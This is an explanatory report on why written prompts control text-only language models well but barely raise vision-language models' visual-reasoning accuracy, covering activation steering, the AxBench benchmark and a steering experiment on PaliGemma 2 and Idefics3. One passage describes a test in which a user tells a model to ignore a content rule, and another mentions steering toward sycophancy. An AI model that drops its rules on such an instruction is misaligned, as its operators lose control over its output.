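# Why direct prompting controls text-only language models well but barely improves vision-language models on visual reasoning

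## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and where prompts and steering act

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph and a written question, it writes an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers usually build a VLM by attaching an image-processing network to an existing text-only language model, called the backbone, and training the combination on images paired with text.

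Direct prompting and steering are two ways to try to change a vision-language model's behavior without retraining it. Direct prompting adds written instructions to the model's input, while steering edits the numbers inside the model as it runs. They act at different points in the computation, so it helps to follow one picture through the model first.

### From pixels to an answer

For example, a user shows PaliGemma 2, a VLM from Google DeepMind, a photograph of a laid table and asks, "Is the cup left of the plate?" *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto et al., 2024) describes a fairly plain design. PaliGemma 2 is one of the two model families that matter most later in this report.

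The software first resizes the photograph to a square, say 448 by 448 pixels, and cuts it into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder, a network, then turns each patch into a list of numbers called a feature vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that in encoders of this type, the network flattens each patch into a vector and then repeatedly mixes information between patches, so the vector for the cup's handle also carries some information about its surroundings. PaliGemma 2 uses an encoder called SigLIP, which Google had already trained to match images with their captions. The encoder receives no text, so it produces the same 1,024 vectors whatever the question.

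These vectors don't have the length the backbone needs, so a small network called the projector converts them. LLaVA, an early open VLM introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a single matrix for this, as does PaliGemma 2. A more complex projector may not help much. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024), which describes PaliGemma 2's predecessor, reports that the average score went from 77.2 to 77.1 when a network with a hidden layer replaced the matrix.

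What comes out of the projector are the visual tokens. Each is a vector of the same length as the vector for a word, though it need not coincide with the vector of any actual word. The question, meanwhile, becomes about eight word tokens, and the backbone looks up a vector for each. The joined input is one sequence:

$$X = [\,P(z_1), \dots, P(z_{1024}),\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,]$$

Here $z_k$ is the encoder's vector for patch $k$, $P$ is the projector, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the word vectors. Visual tokens make up about 99% of this sequence.

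The backbone then passes the sequence through a stack of layers, 26 of them in the smallest PaliGemma 2. A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer updates every hidden state in two steps, which Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

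for token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The second step, the MLP, works on each token separately. Information moves between tokens only in the first step, attention. There the layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to token $i$ a weighted average of what the other tokens hold:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

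The matrix $W_V$ determines what information each token passes on. A real layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each computation is called an attention head. To answer the question about the cup correctly, the model needs its attention heads to carry information about two objects' locations from the visual tokens to the token position where it produces the answer.

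That place is the last position in the sequence. After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state there by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "no" gets the highest probability, the model outputs "no", appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next token.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, call this combination of encoder, projector and backbone the dominant recipe, and the three recent model families they study follow it. The details vary. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), Idefics3, the other VLM that matters here, uses Llama 3.1 as its backbone and merges neighbouring patches, so that a tile of 364 by 364 pixels yields 169 visual tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that use from 70 to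 1,120 visual tokens per image. In the same report, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is an exception to the recipe because it has no vision encoder, and a single large matrix projects raw patches directly into the backbone.

### Which tokens can draw on which

The attention formula lets every token use information from every other token. In practice, a rule called a mask blocks some of these pairs, and two kinds of mask are common.

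The causal mask comes from text-only models, which have to predict each word from the words before it. Under this mask a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives it as a formula:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, are the hidden states of the two tokens multiplied by learned matrices. Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, a later token gets a weight of zero, as it does in Idefics3.

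PaliGemma and PaliGemma 2 instead use a prefix mask, which lets every token in the image and question attend to every other and applies causal masking only to the answer. Beyer and colleagues chose this so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and update their hidden states. They trained other versions with a causal mask on the question, or on both the question and the image, and these did clearly worse on average.

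With the picture first and the question second, the two rules work out like this:

| Token | Causal mask: can draw on | Prefix mask: can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Visual token | itself and earlier visual tokens | the whole picture and the whole question |
| Question token | the whole picture, itself and earlier question tokens | the whole picture and the whole question |
| Answer token | itself and everything before it | itself and everything before it |

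So under a causal mask the hidden states of the visual tokens come out identical for every question that could follow the picture, at every layer. Under a prefix mask they can differ from one question to the next. (The encoder's output stays the same in both cases. Only what the backbone does with it afterwards can change.)

Input order also matters. If the question comes before the image, a causal mask lets the visual tokens attend to it. Most developers' documentation recommends putting the image first (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, 2026), but the standard layout of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 puts text before images (*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* proposes a hybrid mask that lets visual tokens attend to each other in both directions and keeps the causal rule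 for everything else, so they still can't attend to a question that comes later.

### Prompting adds tokens, steering changes them

A direct prompt for the cup question might begin "Pay close attention to the relative positions of objects in the image," an example from *text steers vision*, a post by the researchers who ran the VLM steering experiment. The sentence adds a dozen or so word tokens to the sequence $X$ and changes nothing else directly. Those tokens affect the answer only when other tokens attend to them, so the attention mask and the sentence's position determine which tokens it can influence.

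Steering leaves the input alone. At a chosen layer it adds a fixed vector to the hidden states of chosen tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is a direction meant to represent a concept, such as spatial relations. The later layers then process $h'$ as if the earlier layers had produced it. The experimenter still has three choices to make.

A steering vector affects only the processing that follows the layer where it is added, so a vector added near the top has much less left to influence than one added at layer 5. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) searched the middle layers, where they found that the backbone takes in most of the image information it uses.

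The strength $\alpha$ sets how far to push, but its effect depends on how long the model's hidden states are. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. If hidden states have a length of about 200 and $v$ has length 1, then $\alpha = 50$ adds a vector about a quarter as long as a hidden state. In a model whose hidden states have length 5, the same $\alpha$ would add a vector ten times as long as a hidden state, overwhelming the original content. Because of this difference in scale, Gan and colleagues tried strengths from 10 to 60 for vectors of length 1 in PaliGemma 2, but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3.

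In a VLM, researchers must also choose whether to add the vector to the visual tokens, the text tokens or both. Gan and colleagues never add it at the position that produces the answer, because they want to change how the model processes the image rather than make it output a particular word. Raj, working with text-only models, instead starts steering where the answer begins.

Prompting and steering may not differ much at the smallest scale. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head with everything else held fixed, shifting one existing token by the right vector can exactly reproduce the effect of adding one prompt token, provided the head's matrices meet a technical condition. They do not extend the proof to a whole model, and there is no particular reason to expect a vector computed from a list of concept words to be the right one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea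 that one method can, in principle, exert a kind of influence the other cannot. In a causal-mask model that receives the picture first, the practical difference is that a steering vector can alter the visual tokens, while a prompt after the picture cannot.

### Where steering vectors come from

Gan and colleagues computed all their vectors from the text-only backbone. For each concept, they wrote 20 short sentences and marked one anchor word in each that expresses the concept, such as "left" in "The lamp stands left of the door." They then tried three ways of computing a direction from the hidden states.

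**Mean shift**, also called difference in means, is the average hidden state of the anchor words minus the average hidden state of the other words in the same sentences:

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h(w_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h(t)$$

with $w_1$ to $w_K$ the anchor words and $S$ the other words. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. If "left" sits at (5, 1) and "above" at (3, 1), the anchor average is (4, 1). If the other words average (1, 2), the steering vector is (3, −1). Adding it at $\alpha = 0.5$ moves a hidden state from (2, 2) to (3.5, 1.5).

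**A linear probe** is a classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until anchor words score high and other words low. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -3$, the anchor average above scores 0.98 and the average of the other words 0.05. The steering vector is then $w$. Twenty anchor words are very few for fitting thousands of weights, so Gan and colleagues first compress the hidden states to ten dimensions.

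**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are the dictionary, and $f_i(h)$ measures how much of each one the hidden state contains. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active entries, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given word. The remaining entries, the SAE features, often have a recognisable meaning. For "left", the sum might contain a large amount of a feature active on words for directions, a little of two or three others, and none of the rest. The dictionaries for the Gemma 2 backbones hold about 16,000 features per layer. Gan and colleagues found fewer than ten for each of their concepts and averaged those into one vector.

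### Changing the output and getting it right

When researchers say "steering works" or "prompting works", they can mean either of two things. One is control, meaning that the output changes as requested, such as by mentioning a given topic or agreeing with the user more often. The other is higher accuracy.

A method can control a model's answers without making them more accurate. Suppose a test has 100 pictures, with the cup on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, and a model answers 35 of each half correctly. It says "left" 50 times. A steering vector then changes ten of its "right" answers to "left"; five of these had been correct and five wrong. The model now says "left" 60 times, but its accuracy is still 70%. Control can even reduce accuracy. Gan and colleagues took a direction for "red" from a text-only model and added it to the visual tokens of a yellow-orange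 image. As they increased the strength, the most probable colour word changed to orange and then to red, which was the wrong colour for the image.

Raj explicitly separates behaviour change from accuracy, looking for the steering strength that changes a behaviour most while lowering scores on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. In visual reasoning, accuracy is itself the goal. When a model is asked where the cup is relative to the plate, getting it to talk more about left and right doesn't help if its answer is wrong.

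Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that written instructions control the output of text-only models better than any steering method they compared. Gan and colleagues found that written instructions barely raised VLMs' accuracy on spatial and counting questions, while steering vectors from the text-only backbone did raise it.

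## The evidence that prompting beats steering in text-only models

Prompting became the method to beat because of a result from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling what a language model writes about. A model receives an ordinary request, such as explaining natural selection, and has to work an unrelated concept into its reply, such as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Wu and colleagues tried to get models to do this with written instructions, with steering and with finetuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output.

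They steered two of Google's instruction-tuned text-only models, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, at two layers each, which gave four settings with 500 concepts apiece. The concepts are labels that another language model had written for SAE features, and many are narrow, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 responses that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote another 72 without being told to include it. They computed the steering vectors from these examples, then tested each concept on ten new requests from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday instructions for chat models.

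### How the scoring works

GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge. It gives every reply a 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether the concept appears ($c$), whether the reply relates to the request ($i$), and whether the text is fluent ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}, \qquad S = 0 \text{ if any of the three is } 0$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

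This matters a great deal for steering, because a strong enough vector will nearly always put the concept into the text but may ruin the text in the process. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an over-steered model answers the natural selection request with strings like "a good time will be people! is". The judge gave it 1 for the concept and 0 for the other two ratings, so it scores 0. A milder SAE vector produced "Natural selection was a resounding success!", followed by praise for the attendees. That reply was rated 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. The prompted model compared evolution to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then explained how beak shapes spread through a population of birds. It was rated 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5.

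Under this formula, the lowest score above zero is 1, which a reply gets by scoring 1 on every criterion. So when a method averages 0.3, at least 70% of its replies scored zero. Low averages on AxBench mostly reflect outright failures rather than mediocre replies.

### How the prompts and the steering strengths were chosen

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include related content even where it seems out of context, with worked examples if useful. This prompt preceded the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which repeats this procedure, reports an average prompt length of 93 tokens and a score of 1.079 on the 9B model, almost exactly the original score.

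Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of steering for each concept. They tried 14 strengths, picked the one with the best overall score on five of the ten requests, and reported its score on the other five. Prompting has no strength to adjust, so they scored one reply per request from a single prompt. This difference would, if anything, favour steering.

### The scores

| Method | What it does | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
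|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds a written instruction | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | finetuning: trains small edits to hidden states | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| SFT | finetuning: retrains all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | finetuning: trains small additions to the weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
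| ReFT-r1 | steering: vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean shift | steering: difference between average hidden states | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | steering: the feature that carries the concept's label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | steering: the feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
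| LAT | steering: main direction among differences between hidden states | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| PCA | steering: main direction among hidden states of concept responses | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | steering: weights of a concept classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| SSV | steering: vector trained only to produce the concept | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

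On the small model, prompting has only a small lead. LoReFT slightly outperforms it at layer 10, and ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own steering method, is not far behind. The gap widens on the 9B model, where prompting gains about 0.35 and most of the steering methods gain little or nothing. A plausible reason is that the larger model is better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting but hardly helps steering vectors.

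The methods that Gan and colleagues later used on VLMs are all well down this table. Mean shift averages 0.239, the SAE 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098. The probe's failure is instructive, because it is not a failure to find the concept. When the task was to tell which texts contain a concept, the probe scored 0.940 on a measure where 1 is perfect, practically level with the best method. A direction that is good for recognising a concept can still be nearly useless for producing it. (These are not quite the same vectors as Gan and colleagues' either. AxBench computes them from whole responses, not from single anchor words.)

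*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wu and colleagues checked the judge against five people, who each rated 30 replies. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. So the judge is about as good as one more human rater, on a task where people agree only moderately. That is probably enough to distinguish a score of 1.07 from one of 0.32, but not scores that differ by a few hundredths.

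The choice of concepts is a more serious weakness. Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that AxBench samples its test requests instead of designing them to test the concept.

### Can sparse autoencoders do better?

The SAE result drew the most direct rebuttals. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench picked the wrong features. They find that most SAE features either activate when a concept appears in the input or change what the model writes, and only a few do both. A feature's label describes the inputs that activate it, so a feature with the right label may not be useful for steering. When they kept only features with a measurable effect on the output, the SAE scores on the 9B model nearly tripled. SAEs outscored the other steering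 methods at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. If that best method is ReFT-r1, the layer 20 score is about 0.57, roughly half of what prompting gets.

Jørgensen and Hansen went further in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), claiming in the rest of the title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post and found the best-matching tag, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They then dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

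With these features, steering scored around 0.6 on several forums, level with AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose, presumably because "baseball" is easier to ask for than a typical AxBench concept. So the "simple baselines" in the title do not include prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen say their method is not fully competitive with it.

Even this limited reading of the comparison has two problems. First, AxBench fixes the concept and then has each method produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search for concepts that their SAE handles well. Their results show that the dictionary contains good steering directions, but not that a user who wants a particular concept will find one. Second, they present tuning the strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, which they say uses one value for all features, but Wu and colleagues report in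 the AxBench paper that they chose the strength independently for every concept.

### Methods that catch up with prompting

Other researchers kept the AxBench concepts and changed how the vector is made. These are the scores at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
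| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from a team that overlaps with AxBench's, introduces RePS. This method trains the vector on pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the first reply more likely, and removing its direction from the hidden states should favour the second. RePS beats prompting on the 2B model at layer 10, by 0.756 to 0.698, but loses to it on the larger, newer Gemma-3 models. Prompting scores 1.486 to RePS's 1.230 at 12B, and 1.547 to 1.269 at 27B.

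RePS does have a clear advantage over prompting when a user tries to override the instruction, because the user can contradict a written rule but can't edit a vector. In one test, the model had to avoid certain content while the user told it to ignore that rule. On the 12B model, the RePS vector scored 0.870, while the written rule scored 0.427 at best.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the steering vectors. This network takes a written steering instruction and the main model's hidden states for the current request, and outputs a vector for that request. After training on about 16,000 concepts, it matches prompting on those concepts but scores lower on new ones, with 0.934 against 1.091 on the 9B model. It is also an unusual alternative to prompting, because the second network is itself a shortened copy of Gemma that reads a written instruction.

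Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, made the imitation explicit. They ran the same reply through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the hidden states, which gives the change that the prompt causes at each token. The change turned out to be large at some tokens and close to nothing at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, so it pushes hard in places where a prompt would leave the model alone. Their replacement lets the hidden state set the strength:

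$$h' = h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

Training fits $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered hidden states resemble the prompted ones. A-PSR, the version that does this at every layer, beats prompting on both Gemma-2 models. It does so by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model the replies drift noticeably further from the request.

Results elsewhere are mixed. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards personas such as sycophancy, steering with A-PSR scored about one point higher than prompting on two Llama models and 12 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B, at the same level of coherence. On formatting instructions that a program can check, Gemma-2 9B followed 85.7% with prompting, 71.9% with the best steering method, and 93.1% with a prompt and a vector together. That test is a little unfair to steering, since some instructions specify a number ("include two sections")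 that a single vector cannot encode.

Some steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench's own score, so the original ranking no longer fully holds. These methods learn from many examples of the desired output or from the effects of prompts themselves. Mean shift and the linear probe have not overtaken prompting.

The broadest recent comparison is less favourable to steering. Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models in October 2026 and recorded side effects on eleven measures, including exam questions, mathematics, social bias and refusals. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. A-PSR raised the concept score on the 9B model by 1.30 points, and the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Part of their data for the 2B model shows the trade:

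| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Mean shift | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

An average over eleven measures depends on how much each one counts, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. No method beat prompting on both concept and side effects in over 99% of the weightings on both models. When they let a few measures dominate the average, the figure fell to about 90%. Someone who cares only about getting the concept into the text could still reasonably choose A-PSR. Mean shift is worse than prompting in every column.

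### AxBench does not check whether answers are correct

None of AxBench's three scores depends on whether a reply is true. The judge's instructions are to rate relevance by topic alone, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", and fluency only by how the text reads. A cheerful, well-written reply to the natural selection request could score 2 on all three even if it wrongly explained that giraffes got long necks by stretching for leaves.

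The task also suits prompting unusually well, because the model has to mention something and instruction tuning prepares it to follow a sentence telling it to do so. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair to steering for this reason. The same advantage seems unlikely to carry over to a task where the model already has to answer a question correctly and gets it wrong.

Yang and colleagues measure accuracy on exam questions and mathematics problems, but they do so to see how much steering damages it. Their vectors represent AxBench concepts rather than skills the questions require. Even so, some weak vectors slightly raised the 2B model's exam scores, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A vector's effect on accuracy can therefore depend on its direction, and Gan and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in VLMs.

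## The experiment in which prompting barely helped vision-language models

Gan and colleagues wanted to know whether steering vectors made from text keep working after developers turn a language model into a VLM. They included prompting for comparison because it was the strongest method in AxBench. The finding that prompts barely help is therefore something of a by-product, and they put much less work into it than into the finding about steering. They mentioned prompting in the 2025 abstract but dropped it from the abstract of the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

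They tested three VLMs. PaliGemma2-3B and PaliGemma2-10B use Gemma 2 2B and 9B as their backbones, the same two sizes that AxBench steered, and Idefics3-8B uses Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from the text-only versions were not certain to work in the VLMs. Steiner and colleagues trained every part of PaliGemma 2, including the backbone, on a billion multimodal examples, so its backbone differs somewhat from the model that the vectors come from.

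### The color test

In the first test, Gan and colleagues used a vector for "red" to change PaliGemma2-10B's answer about the color of a yellow-orange image. They applied the vector at layer 20 and took it from an SAE for the text-only Gemma 2 9B. The answer was still yellow-orange at a strength of 25, but changed to orange at 50 and red at 75. Other colors shifted in much the same way. The answer for a green image passed through teal when steered towards blue, and the answer for a purple image passed through pink when steered towards red.

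The test shows that a direction found in text still has an orderly effect when added to visual tokens. The model's answer moves from yellow to red through in-between colors such as orange, whereas one might expect it to jump straight to red if the vector simply made the word "red" more likely. Gan and colleagues conclude that steering is "changing how it sees". That goes further than the evidence, because "orange" probably also lies between "yellow" and "red" in the way a language model represents words, and the mixing could happen there.

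### Vectors for spatial relations and counting

For the main experiment, Gan and colleagues made vectors for four broader concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. They used 20 simple sentences for each concept, with anchor words such as "three" in "There are three apples" and "on" in "The cat is on the table". From these sentences they computed a mean shift, a linear probe and an SAE vector. For the SAE vector, they looked for features that were active on the anchor words, then had OpenAI's o3-mini discard any that did not match the concept.

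A counting vector made this way averages over several number words, so it does not stand for any particular number. The spatial vector likewise mixes "on" with "under". Neither contains the right answer to a question, which makes this a better test than the one with "red". (A vector could still happen to favor one answer over another.)

They then had to choose where to add each vector and how strongly. To narrow down the layers, they blocked attention to the visual tokens after each layer in turn and measured how far accuracy fell. This left 16 layers per model, for example layers 5 to 20 of the 26 in PaliGemma2-3B. They could add the vector to the visual tokens, the text tokens or both. With six strengths per layer, each of these three options had 96 settings.

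The questions for this search came from CV-Bench, a collection of visual reasoning tasks with sections on spatial relations and counting. Each section has around 700 questions. Gan and colleagues used 500 to 600 of them to pick the best setting and kept 150 for the final test.

### The prompting baseline

Gan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for instructions that would make a VLM focus on a given concept when answering questions about images. They requested 30 instructions per concept, three at each of ten word limits from 5 to 50 words. They tried all 30 on the training questions and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

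One of the longer prompts includes an instruction to consider "whether items are above, below, left, right, inside, or outside of other objects". The worked examples for spatial questions use a much shorter prompt: "Emphasize objects' positions relative to each other." This sentence appears between the question and an instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct option or, for some counting questions, only the number.

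So the baseline tests thirty versions of one kind of prompt, "pay attention to positions." GPT-4o was not asked for prompts that tell the model to list the objects, describe the picture or work in steps, and the format instruction would have prevented the model from writing any of that down. If all thirty prompts have roughly no effect, the one that scores best on the training questions wins mostly by luck, and its advantage should disappear on new questions.

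The models may matter as much as the prompts. AxBench used instruction-tuned models, whereas Steiner and colleagues built PaliGemma 2 from Gemma 2 models that had not been instruction-tuned. The model card for Google's *paligemma2-3b-mix-448*, a ready-to-use version of the 3B model, lists a few fixed templates, such as "answer en" followed by a question. Gan and colleagues used that template but put two instructions where the question should go. Google also warns that the model is not a multi-turn chatbot and that, without further training, it may perform worse on tasks than general-purpose models.

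Idefics3 is a better candidate for prompting because its backbone is the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. But *Building and better understanding vision-language models* reports that the model was trained mainly on short answers, was not later aligned with human preferences, and "can sometimes struggle to follow instructions" when prompts are more challenging.

### The CV-Bench results come down to a few questions

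On spatial relations, the chosen prompt lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on both PaliGemma 2 models and raised it by 2.0 on Idefics3. On counting, it changed accuracy by +1.3, −0.7 and 0.0 points.

Mean shift did best on PaliGemma2-3B. Adding the spatial vector to both visual and text tokens raised accuracy on relations from 76.0% to 83.3%. Mean shift improved counting less, by 1.3 to 2.7 points in the main comparison, though Gan and colleagues report gains of up to 3.3 points in their abstract.

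With 150 test questions, one answer is worth 0.67 points. The prompt's worst result, −2.0, is three questions. The best result for steering, +7.3, is eleven, or 125 correct answers instead of 114. The standard error of an accuracy near 76% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{150}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. A different 150 questions of the same kind could easily have put the unsteered model anywhere from 69% to 83%.

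This overstates the uncertainty a little, because both methods answered the same questions. Only the questions whose result changed matter for the comparison. If a method has no real effect, each change is like a coin toss, as likely to turn a wrong answer right as the reverse. The strongest possible evidence is that all $n$ changes went the same way, which would happen by chance with probability

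$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

That gives a lower limit on $p$ for every result:

| Change in accuracy | Net number of questions | Lowest possible $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 points | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 points | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2.7 points | 4 | 0.13 |
| 3.3 points | 5 | 0.06 |
| 7.3 points | 11 | 0.001 |

Researchers usually want $p$ below 0.05. None of the prompting results on CV-Bench can meet that threshold, so they are not evidence that prompts help or hurt. The counting gains from mean shift can't meet it either. The 7.3-point gain can, depending on how many correct answers steering made wrong. If steering corrected 15 answers and made 4 wrong, $p$ is about 0.02, but if it corrected 20 and made 9 wrong, $p$ is about 0.06.

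Picking the best steering result can also exaggerate the benefit of steering, because each model has nine steering results per task (three kinds of vector, each on three choices of tokens) and only one prompting result. If all nine were useless and each just flipped ten answers at random, the net change would typically be about three questions in either direction, and the best of nine independent attempts would gain 3 points on average. The nine are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Three points is about the size of the counting gains but well short of 7.3.

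Another detail suggests that the search may have missed the best setting. For spatial relations on PaliGemma2-3B, it chose layer 5 and strength 1.0, the lowest layer and the highest mean-shift strength that Gan and colleagues tried, so a lower layer or a higher strength might have worked better.

They also found that the vector for attributes, made from words like "red" and "beautiful", improved answers about spatial relations. They suggest that this vector helps the model identify the relevant objects. That could be right, but the benefit may also have little to do with the concept. A random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison, but their main results do not include one.

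### Five further datasets

Gan and colleagues took the best layer, strength and prompt from CV-Bench and applied them to five other datasets. The results on those five are better evidence than the CV-Bench results, because the layer and strength were chosen using CV-Bench.

What'sUp-A has photographs of two household objects, with one on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. What'sUp-B is similar, but the objects are closer in size. In the BLINK questions, the model sees a picture with two boxes drawn on it and picks the one that fits an object better. The counting tests used CLEVR, which has computer-generated scenes of simple 3D shapes, and Super-CLEVR, a more complex version.

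The table gives the accuracy of the unmodified model and the change in points for each method.

| Dataset | Model | Unmodified | Prompting | SAE | Linear probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | PaliGemma2-3B | 62.7 | −3.3 | +9.1 | +15.8 | +12.7 |
| | PaliGemma2-10B | 68.5 | +2.5 | +11.6 | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 62.2 | +1.3 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| What'sUp-B | PaliGemma2-3B | 60.6 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −3.1 | −0.3 |
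| | PaliGemma2-10B | 81.8 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 52.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +5.0 | +11.5 |
| BLINK | PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| | PaliGemma2-10B | 51.6 | 0.0 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +6.2 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 53.6 | +1.0 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| CLEVR | PaliGemma2-3B | 52.4 | +2.7 | +18.2 | +4.0 | +14.7 |
| | PaliGemma2-10B | 70.7 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +0.9 | +9.8 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 59.8 | +5.3 | +28.2 | +24.7 | +34.2 |
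| Super-CLEVR | PaliGemma2-3B | 26.9 | +1.1 | +5.1 | +3.4 | +6.3 |
| | PaliGemma2-10B | 40.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 66.5 | −2.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| **Average** | | | **+1.0** | **+6.0** | **+3.9** | **+7.6** |

In their post about the work, Gan and colleagues lead with gains of 15.8 points on spatial reasoning and 34.2 on counting. These are the largest gains in the table for each task, and they come from different methods on different models. The probe that raised PaliGemma2-3B's spatial reasoning score by 15.8 points did not improve Idefics3's score on the same pictures.

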